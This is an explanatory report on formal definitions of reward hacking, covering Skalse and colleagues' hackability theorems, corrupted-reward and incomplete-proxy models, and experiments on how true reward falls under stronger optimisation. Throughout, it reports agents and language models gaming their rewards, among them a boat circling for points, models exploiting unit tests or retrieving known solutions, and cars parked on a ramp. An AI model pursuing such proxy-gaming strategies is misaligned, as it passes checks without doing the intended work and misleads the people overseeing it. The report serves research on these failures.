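# Formal definitions of reward hacking

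## What a formal definition of reward hacking has to capture

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the reward it is given while doing badly at what its designers wanted. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts towards whatever earns more. The designers choose how to compute the reward, but they can seldom measure what they want directly, so they usually settle for a stand-in, called the proxy reward. The true reward would score what they actually want.

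The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the game, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, knocking them over each time they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. The failure therefore depended on the course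 as well as the score.

For language models, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as a proxy for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code. On this account, a model hacks when it pursues an undesirable strategy that "scores highly but is not the intended behavior". In one of Rogero's cases, the software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming tasks. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Both the boat and the coding model illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

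Nobody disputes the boat. But the ordinary phrase settles surprisingly little once the cases get harder.

A definition first has to settle whether "reward hacking" describes a flaw in the reward function, present before training begins, or something a particular trained agent does. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", where training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function rewards it, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task it was given in words. Either can occur without the other. A reward function that slightly over-rewards the word "genuinely" produces exploitation without cheating, and a model can learn to cheat from documents about reward hacking without any faulty reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) divides the term further, into exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible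 tests, and tampering with the environment that runs the tests, and warns against pooling them into one rate. The definitions in this literature mostly concern exploitation of a reward, because they cannot be written down without a reward function.

The informal definition also leaves open how good a proxy must be before its failure counts as hacking. If someone had trained the boat with random numbers as its reward, it would have raced badly, but nobody would have called that hacking. The word seems to apply only when the proxy has some merit. Designers often have good reasons for the proxy they pick. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, final victory is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly reward the game score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed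 monsters over and over.

A formal definition also has to specify how bad the result must be. An agent trained on a proxy will rarely be exactly optimal under the true reward, and as Laidlaw (2025) points out in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a policy reasonably close to optimal is probably fine. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that a result can fall short of the best possible without being harmful, and can be harmful (a robot knocks over a vase) without being a catastrophe. Any threshold needs a reference point, and there are several to choose from.

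### Policies, returns and visit counts

Researchers define reward hacking formally using the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t.

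Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use an example small enough to do by hand. Picture it as two rooms, A and B. The agent starts in either with probability ½. At each step it has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", and both always work, so going to the room it is already in means staying put. The discount factor is ½. The reward depends on the room and the action:

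- in A, going to A pays 0 and going to B pays 3;
- in B, going to A pays 2 and going to B pays 1.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, and there are four here: always go to A, stay put, always go to B, and always switch. Every other policy randomises in at least one state. The return of a policy, written J, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns.

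Starting from A, "always switch" earns 3, then 2, then 3 again, and so on, for a discounted total of 3 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 2/8 + … = 16/3. Starting from B, the discounted total is 2 + 3/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 14/3. The return is the average of these two totals, which is 5.

We can also get the same number from the policy's visit counts (some papers say "occupancy measure"), which record how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Under "always switch", an agent that starts in A leaves A for B at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted count of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. An agent that starts in B does so at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a count of 2/3. The average is 1. By symmetry, the count for leaving B for A is also 1, and the other two counts are 0. Multiplying each reward by its count and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

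This works for every policy and every reward function. Each time the agent takes action a in state s at step t, it collects R(s,a) times γ^t. Group those terms by state and action, and the return becomes

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a),

where F(s,a) is the visit count of policy π for that state and action, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The four deterministic policies come out as follows.

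| Policy | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Return is therefore linear in visit counts. If one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function. Return is not linear in the action probabilities. If an agent tosses one coin at the start and then either always goes to A or always goes to B, its visit counts are the average of the two rows, and its return is 2. If it instead tosses a new coin at every step, all four counts become 0.5, and its return is 3. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a hallway, where picking a direction and sticking to it is very different from choosing left or right anew at each step.

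The discounted visits to a room must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. For room A, writing AB for the count of moves from A to B and so on, that gives AA + AB = ½ + ½(AA + BA). Room B has a matching equation. There are four unknowns and two equations, and no count can be negative, so the possible visit counts fill a flat four-sided figure whose corners are the four rows of the table. Randomised policies give the points on the edges and in the interior. The one-coin mixture above also lies inside the figure, and an ordinary policy without memory that stays put with probability ¾ in either room gives the same visit counts.

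By a standard result, the possible visit counts in any finite Markov decision process form a convex polytope (a flat-sided solid without dents, in any number of dimensions), and every corner comes from a deterministic policy. The counts satisfy one equation per state, so at a corner only one action in each visited state has a non-zero count. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

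### A proxy in the two rooms

The polytope depends on the environment and the discount factor, not on the reward. A true reward and a proxy reward define two different linear functions on the same polytope, and training changes the policy to increase the proxy function.

Suppose the rewards above are the true ones, but the designers can only detect the agent staying in B. Their proxy gives a reward of 1 for that and 0 for everything else, so a policy's proxy return is its B-to-B count. "Always go to B" has the highest proxy return, 1.5. Its true return is 3, which is halfway between the worst possible return, 1, and the best, 5, and the same as tossing a coin at every step. It is unclear whether this is reward hacking, because the result looks like a failure compared with the best policy but is a clear improvement on "always go to A".

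Definitions in recent papers would give different answers because they apply the term to different things. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies it to policy updates. An update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. By that rule, going from "always switch" to "always go to B" is hacking, since the proxy return rises from 0 to 1.5 while the true return falls from 5 to 3. Going from "always go to A" to "always go to B" is not, since both returns rise. This dependence on the starting policy may be right for screening updates one at a time, but it means the definition can't be used to classify a finished policy on its own.

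*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy is far greater than the true reward for some state and action. This fits the boat in the lagoon, but the definition misses some cases of reward hacking and includes some harmless proxies. In the two rooms, the proxy never exceeds the true reward, so the definition is not met, yet the policy that is best by the proxy forgoes two fifths of the achievable return. Conversely, if the proxy is the true reward with 100 added to every entry, every state and action meets the definition. But the visit counts of any policy here sum to 2, so every return rises by 200, all policies keep their order, and optimising the proxy still leads to the best one. Reward hacking depends on how a proxy ranks whole policies, which comparing individual entries can miss. Skalse and colleagues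 start from the ranking and treat hackability as a property of a pair of reward functions.

### Two earlier formal treatments

Two papers had already formalized parts of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds to the Markov decision process a corruption function that turns each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. In the boat example, this function raises the observed reward on the loop, where the true reward is 0. Regret is the gap between the true reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected. The paper's main negative result is that if the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so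 that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and any gain in true reward in one is matched by an equal loss in the other.

Everitt and colleagues' model is too general to define reward hacking, because any pair of a true and an observed reward function fits it. For example, a channel that halves every reward counts as corrupt, even though it leaves all policies in the right order. Regret measures how much an agent loses, but Everitt and colleagues set no threshold above which that loss counts as hacking.

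*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of what the human values. It models the state of the world as a list of attributes. The human's utility rises with each attribute, a resource constraint forces trade-offs between them, and the proxy rewards only some of them. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, maximizing it raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero. Compared with the even split, the proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

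That loss is limited. Under their main theorem, the condition for unlimited loss is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then, for any continuous, increasing and incomplete proxy and any u, optimising the proxy eventually drives utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens because, from any state with utility above u, the agent can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits to raise one it includes, so the proxy's optimum is never one of those states.

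The theorem's conclusion can fail without this condition. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and that sum may not exceed 10. Optimizing a proxy that counts only the first attribute will reduce the second to its minimum, but each unit taken from the second adds a unit to the first, so utility is still 10, the best possible. Skalse and colleagues describe the theorem as applying only where marginal utility decreases and opportunity cost increases. The theorem also covers only proxies that omit something the designers care about, not those that include everything but weight it wrongly.

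## When a proxy can rank two policies the wrong way round

Skalse and colleagues ask when optimising a proxy could lead to worse behaviour. They assume nothing about the route that training takes through the possible policies, because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results vary from run to run. Without such an assumption, what they can check is whether the proxy and the true reward ever put two policies in opposite orders. (The paper goes by two names. The proceedings of the NeurIPS conference list it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, while the preprint has "Reward Hacking" in its title.)

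Their Definition 1 starts from a fixed environment and a fixed set of policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable relative to a set of policies if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. A reversal requires both rankings to be strict, so a tie under either reward function does not count.

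Two reward functions are equivalent if they put all the policies in the set in the same order, ties included. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. Equivalent reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other. A trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to any other, since it ranks no policy above another and so there is no ranking to reverse. A trivial reward function need not be constant. For example, in the two rooms of the previous section, the rewards could be −0.5 for staying in A, −1.5 for leaving A, 1.5 for leaving B and 0.5 for staying in B. When these are multiplied by the visit counts and added up, every policy has a return of 0.

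A simplification is the kind of proxy that would help designers. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if it turns at least one of R₁'s strict preferences into a tie, reverses none of them, and keeps all of R₁'s ties. Such a proxy would leave out some of what the designers care about but never rank a worse policy above a better one.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. The true reward is 1 for each room, written [1, 1, 1].

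Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen. A policy that scores higher than another on this proxy cleans at least one more of the attic and the bedroom. The other policy can make up at most 1 by cleaning the kitchen, so at worst the two tie in true return. The proxy and the true reward are therefore an unhackable pair. The proxy is not a simplification, though, because it ranks "attic only" above "kitchen only", while the true reward ranks them equally.

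Suppose the proxy now counts only the attic, with reward values [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

A designer might instead reward every room equally. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy rewards are [1, 1, 1], any two rooms are worth more than any one room under both, so the proxy reverses no rankings and is a simplification. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, cleaning the kitchen alone (3) becomes better than cleaning the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the proxy still ranks the two rooms higher.

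A proxy can safely omit rooms only if their combined value is no more than the smallest gap between any two totals that the proxy tells apart. The paper suggests a weaker condition, that everything left out matters less, taken together, than any one thing kept. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.6 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. This meets the paper's condition, but the proxy ranks cleaning the bedroom alone above cleaning the attic and kitchen, 1.5 to 1, while the true reward ranks it below, 1.5 to 1.6. The paper's appendix concedes that there is no obvious simple rule for what a designer can safely leave out.

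All of this holds only for deterministic policies. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], as before, but the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. The proxy ranks the first policy higher and the true reward ranks the second higher, so [1, 1, 0] is hackable when the robot can randomise.

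### Why randomising leaves no room for safe proxies

A policy's chances of cleaning each of the three rooms are the coordinates of a point in a cube, whose corners are the eight deterministic policies. Both returns are linear on this cube. The true return rises fastest in the direction that increases all three chances equally, while the proxy return rises fastest in a direction that increases only the chances for the attic and bedroom. Because these directions differ, some change of policy must raise one return and lower the other. For example, one policy cleans each room 50 percent of the time, and another cleans the attic and bedroom 40 percent of the time and the kitchen 90 percent. Switching from the first to the second raises the true return from 1.5 to 1.7 and lowers the proxy return from 1 to 0.8.

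The same argument works in any finite Markov decision process, with visit counts in place of the cube. Take two non-trivial reward functions. Within the flat space that contains the polytope of visit counts, each has a direction of steepest increase. Call these directions u₁ and u₂, scaled to length 1, and consider a small step in the direction v = u₁ − u₂. The first return changes in proportion to

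u₁·v = 1 − u₁·u₂,

and the second in proportion to

u₂·v = u₁·u₂ − 1.

The dot product of two different vectors of length 1 is less than 1. So unless u₁ and u₂ are the same, the step raises the first return and lowers the second. If they are the same, the two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

The step can be arbitrarily short, so it only needs a starting policy that can be varied slightly in every direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that room to vary the action probabilities gives room to vary the visit counts. A policy that takes every action with positive probability visits every state, so dividing each visit count by the total for its state recovers the action probabilities. This mapping is continuous in both directions, so a small ball of policies corresponds to a region with volume among the visit counts. Their Theorem 1 follows: if a set of policies contains an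 open set (a region with volume), then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set of policies are equivalent.

The set of all policies contains such a region, so any proxy for a non-trivial true reward is equivalent to it, trivial or hackable. The claim in the paper's abstract that two reward functions can be unhackable only if "one of them is constant" is too strong, because it leaves out equivalent rewards, such as the true reward doubled. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) allows for scaling but describes an unhackable proxy as a multiple of the true reward, which leaves out the true reward with a constant added.

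The result depends on linearity. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, contrasts it with two functions of a number x: tanh, an S-shaped curve that always rises, and ReLU, which is 0 for negative x and equal to x otherwise. ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value but never ranks two numbers in the opposite order from tanh, so safe simplifications exist for functions in general.

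By Corollary 2, Theorem 1 still applies under two restrictions meant to exclude policies that training would never produce. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for a δ below 1. The theorem applies because both sets contain a region with volume. In the robot example, cleaning the attic and bedroom is optimal under the proxy [1, 1, 0], and its proxy and true returns are both 2. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 95 percent of the time, is nearly deterministic and has a nearly optimal proxy return of 1.95, yet its true return is 2.95. According to Skalse's summary, considering only policies close to a given base policy does not help either.

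### Finite sets of policies

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, have no volume. For these, Theorem 2 states that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually deforms the true reward into its negative, which flips every strict preference. Because returns change continuously, the first preference to flip must pass through a tie, and the reward function at that tie is the proxy. For example, if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], lowering the kitchen's reward leaves the order of the eight deterministic policies unchanged until the kitchen reaches 1.5 and ties with the bedroom. The resulting proxy, [1, 1.5, 1.5], is unhackable. Lowering the kitchen's reward further, to 1.4, ranks it below the bedroom and makes the proxy hackable.

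Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues corrected the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The original theorem requires only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. Suppose it contains just those two, and the true reward favours one of them. Any non-trivial proxy is then either equivalent to the true reward, if it favours the same policy, or hackable, if it favours the other. As the true reward is gradually changed into its negative, the two policies tie only when the reward is trivial. The same problem arises for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line, because return changes at a constant rate along the line and the reward function determines only which end is better. The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that do not all lie on one line. The oversight is minor, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues say, because realistic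 sets of policies easily meet this condition.

A more serious limit is that the proxies this proof gives are not much use, because a designer who could write one down would nearly have the true reward already. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that the theorem holds essentially because a small change to the true reward gives a different reward function that is almost the same on the finite set.

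Simplifications are harder to find, because they must also preserve every tie. Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial one exists. Each tie between two policies fixes a direction in visit counts along which the simplified reward must stay flat. Count the independent directions that the ties fix, and compare them with the independent directions in which the policies differ at all. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the ties leave at least two directions free. If they leave only one, the designer can scale the reward or reverse it, and the only new ties come from making it trivial. (The theorem as printed counts independent visit-count vectors rather than independent differences between them. That makes the total one too high, the same slip as in Theorem 2.)

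In the two-room example, the visit counts lie in a plane. The four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict orders, but Skalse and colleagues find by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. This is because only the reward's direction within the plane affects the order. As that direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, and these 12 ties divide the circle into 12 arcs, one for each order.

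Every arc has a tie at each end, so each strict order has two non-trivial simplifications. For example, if the order from worst to best is "always go to A", "stay put", "always go to B", "always switch", a simplification can tie the bottom two or the top two, but no reward function ties the middle two and keeps the others in place. The true reward from the previous section, with returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, has no non-trivial simplification because it already ties the bottom two, which leaves only one free direction.

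### Errors in the model of the world

Some agents learn a world model, an estimate of how their environment responds to actions, and plan or train inside it. Such an agent can go wrong even with exactly the right reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Definition 1 to this case by fixing the reward and comparing two transition functions, the real one and the model's. The two are exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under one transition function but a lower return under the other. The paper proves that, on any set of policies with volume, any two transition functions that are non-trivial and not equivalent are exploitable.

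The proof needs a different method because return is not linear in the transition probabilities, and a policy's visit counts change with the transition function. Bhamidipaty and colleagues work with action probabilities instead, where return is a ratio of two polynomials. If the two returns have different directions of steepest increase at some policy, some short step from that policy raises one return and lowers the other, as before. If the directions agree throughout a region with volume, the two returns must rank all policies alike, because a ratio of polynomials is determined everywhere by its values on such a region. The argument also covers returns under two reward functions, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

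Theorem 2 has no counterpart here. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses among three policies in a world with two states. Whatever the transitions, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third falls between them. Every transition function gives the same order, so there is no non-equivalent pair.

### Objections to the definition

The definition treats some useless proxies as safe. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every true reward, although an agent trained on it might do anything. The negated true reward counts as hackable, but Laidlaw and colleagues object that it was never a reasonable proxy. Marklund and colleagues also point out that hackability doesn't determine how well the trained agent performs. For example, an agent that fully optimises [1, 1, 0] cleans at least two of the three rooms.

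The definition is also symmetric, so a hackable pair of proxy and true rewards remains hackable if the two are swapped. Designers worry only about the proxy return going up while the true return goes down. Skalse and colleagues reply that considering only sequences of policies with rising proxy return gives the same definition, because whenever the two rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, moving from the policy with the lower proxy return to the other is such a sequence.

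That reply works only if training might reach the starting policy, and Skalse and colleagues grant that it often won't. For example, a policy that solves climate change but leaves one plate dirty ranks below ordinary dishwashing by the proxy and far above it by the true reward. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy, and the wrong ranking does no harm if training never comes near it. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple policies with low proxy return and high true return. Training may pass through these early on, so designers learn to trust the proxy before the true return falls.

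One proposal is a probabilistic version of the definition, which would weight misordered policies by how likely training is to encounter them. This would require assumptions about how training behaves, which the original definition deliberately avoids. In one example, an agent controlling Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal, started cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

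The definition treats small reversals the same as large ones. With true reward [1, 1, 1] and randomised policies, the proxies [1, 1, 0.99], [1, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0] are all hackable. But when the proxy ranks one policy above another, the first policy's true return can be lower by at most 0.01, 1 and 2 respectively. The paper proposes an approximate version that would count a reversal only when the true returns differ by more than ε. With ε = 0.5, only [1, 1, 0.99] would be unhackable.

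Skalse and colleagues leave both versions for future work. For world models, Bhamidipaty and colleagues obtain a guarantee from a similar relaxation, which counts a reversal only if the gap exceeds ε under both transition functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation distance), no such reversal exists when 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, is below √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers planning up to about 10 steps ahead.

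### From hackable to hacked

A proxy is hackable if the set of policies contains a reversed pair. Hacking happens when training moves an agent to a policy with a higher proxy return but a lower true return. This can't happen with an unhackable proxy, but hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues write. For example, the proxy that rewards only staying in B is hackable, yet some changes of policy raise both returns.

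Later writers often blur this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says the original paper formalises reward hacking as the regime where optimising an imperfect proxy strictly decreases true performance, but Definition 1 doesn't mention optimisation. Dharna and colleagues cite the paper for an even looser description, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to get reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives its own informal definition but reports the unhackability condition correctly. The original paper's abstract contributes to the confusion, because it announces a formal definition of "reward hacking" and then describes hacking informally. Readers who combine that description with Theorem 1 will wrongly conclude that optimising any imperfect proxy makes things worse.

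Skalse and colleagues come close to this mistake in their discussion. They treat the reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, as a proxy for a reward that captures broad human values. The two are hackable by Theorem 1, and they infer that reward functions must encode broad values "or risk being hacked". They also argue that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". They therefore recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

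The first step is sound if a reward function can represent broad values. A dishwashing reward is neither trivial nor equivalent to the reward for everything people care about, so a reversal exists. But the conclusion about safety does not follow. The reversal might involve a robot that smashes a vase to reach the sink sooner, which training could plausibly find. It might also involve a robot that solves climate change and leaves a plate dirty. Theorem 1 does not distinguish between the two. Validating a policy before deployment is still sensible, and the paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from its results.

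The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a broad reward to a narrow one unless the broad one is exactly right. A reward function that captured human values almost perfectly but slightly underrated one of them would be hackable in the same sense as one that counted only clean dishes.

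## How true reward falls as the proxy is optimised harder

Skalse and colleagues left training out of their definition, so agents may never reach a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Experiments are needed to find out whether optimising a proxy lowers true return, and the answer depends on what optimising "harder" means. Researchers have compared agents of different capability, and they have also moved a single agent gradually towards the proxy's maximum.

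### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on proxy rewards in four simulated environments and recorded both the proxy and a true reward they had defined for each environment. In a traffic simulator, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In a COVID simulator, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the other two environments, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes and flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

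"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" uses nine proxies with three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the same terms as the true reward but weights them incorrectly. A proxy with an ontological error measures the same concept differently, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error covers too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

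Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They varied it mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which they called a phase transition.

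| Environment | Proxy | Error | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
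| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the highway merge. Cars on a ramp try to join a busy straight road, and the agent sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there. Cars on the main road greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to brake, so average speed rises. Average commute time also rises, because the people on the ramp are stuck.

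Suppose 20 cars all travel at 25 metres per second. If one stops and the other 19 speed up to 28, the average speed rises from 25 to 26.6. The stopped car adds only a single zero to the average, but its commute keeps getting longer until it moves again.

More capability did not always hurt. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger agents flew better, survived longer and so collected more points, which were the true reward. (Some agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start while the game ran on, which earned a high proxy reward.)

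At least one of the five falls depends heavily on which function is called the "true reward". In the glucose case, the proxy is a medical measure of risk, and the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who may struggle to pay. Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. A doctor might well call the risk measure the true reward and the expected cost the proxy, in which case the larger agents would be doing better.

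The checks are also less clear-cut than the main experiment. When agents could control acceleration more finely, true reward fell but proxy reward stayed roughly constant, which is closer to a tie under the proxy than to a reversal. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised true reward and then lowered it. The table lists that kind of proxy as harmless, presumably because the table records changes with network size. The count of five therefore depends on how the researchers varied capability.

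To test whether poor proxies explained the hacking, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent, once very early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. Hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive at both points, though lower after training. The merge case, the paper's leading example, was the only one with a negative correlation. The paper's appendix reports the most hacking where the correlation was negative and none where it was very high, so a positive correlation is not enough for safety, but a stronger one seems to help.

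The paper gives no formal criterion for a phase transition. It describes a critical threshold at which proxy reward rapidly rises and true reward rapidly drops, and marks these points on its plots, but doesn't define "rapidly" numerically. The experiments covered a limited number of network sizes, so a steep but smooth decline between two of them would look like a jump. The change in behaviour is better evidence of a phase transition, since parking on the ramp is a different behaviour from merging slowly. Such a change is hard to predict from smaller agents. It was also hard to detect afterwards. The researchers tried several detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and each did little better than guessing on at least one task.

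These agents were small and specialised. For language models, *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models exploited the tests on a standard set of programming problems, before and after training on a different task with an exploitable reward. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, the rate rose from 4 to 41 percent after fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. General ability seems to matter less. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games and tested twelve models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often without cheating (58.3 percent of games) and Gemma 4 31B least often (39.6 percent), but they cheated in almost the same share of trials (9.5 and 9.0 percent).

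### Measuring the fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the environment fixed and varied only how strongly the policy optimises the proxy. They needed measures of the proxy's error, the optimisation pressure and the resulting damage.

The measure for the first is the angle between the two rewards' directions of steepest increase, within the flat space that contains the polytope of visit counts. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards are equivalent.

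Optimisation pressure, written λ, runs from 0 (a uniformly random policy) to 1 (the best policy under the proxy). One method gives the agent a bonus for randomness, equal to a weight α times the entropy of its action probabilities, and sets λ = e^(−α). As α shrinks, the bonus matters less and the policy concentrates on actions that yield high proxy reward. The other method gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best proxy return available after taking that action.

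To measure the damage, they rescale both returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Writing J₀ for true return and π_λ for the policy at pressure λ, the Goodhart drop is

drop = (highest J₀(π_λ) at any λ) − J₀(π₁).

(The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which makes every drop negative.)

The experiments used grids, trees and randomly generated environments, all small enough to store a value for every state in a table. For each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions. They took one as the true reward and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. True reward dropped in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases.

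The paper's introduction says the effect occurs "with high probability", which is hard to reconcile with the measured rate of 19.3 percent. A later description, "common (albeit not universal)", fits better. The rate is not an estimate for the proxies that designers write, because it depends on how many of the sampled proxies are blends close to the true reward, which seldom produce a drop. It also counts drops of any size. The impossibility theorem implies that practically all of these proxies are hackable, yet in about four fifths of cases full optimisation left true return at its highest point.

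### Why true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop by following the path of steepest ascent, which always changes the visit counts in the available direction that raises proxy return fastest. They expect most training methods to roughly follow this path. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, and true return rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and continue along that face, and the new direction may lower true return.

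The following example was invented for this report. Suppose two coordinates describe a policy's visit counts, and their possible values fill a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high. The starting policy is at (2, 0.5). The proxy reward is (1, 1), so proxy return is the sum of the coordinates. The true reward is (−1, 2), so true return is twice the second coordinate minus the first. The optimisation path moves diagonally to the top edge at (2.5, 1), then right along that edge to the corner at (4, 1).

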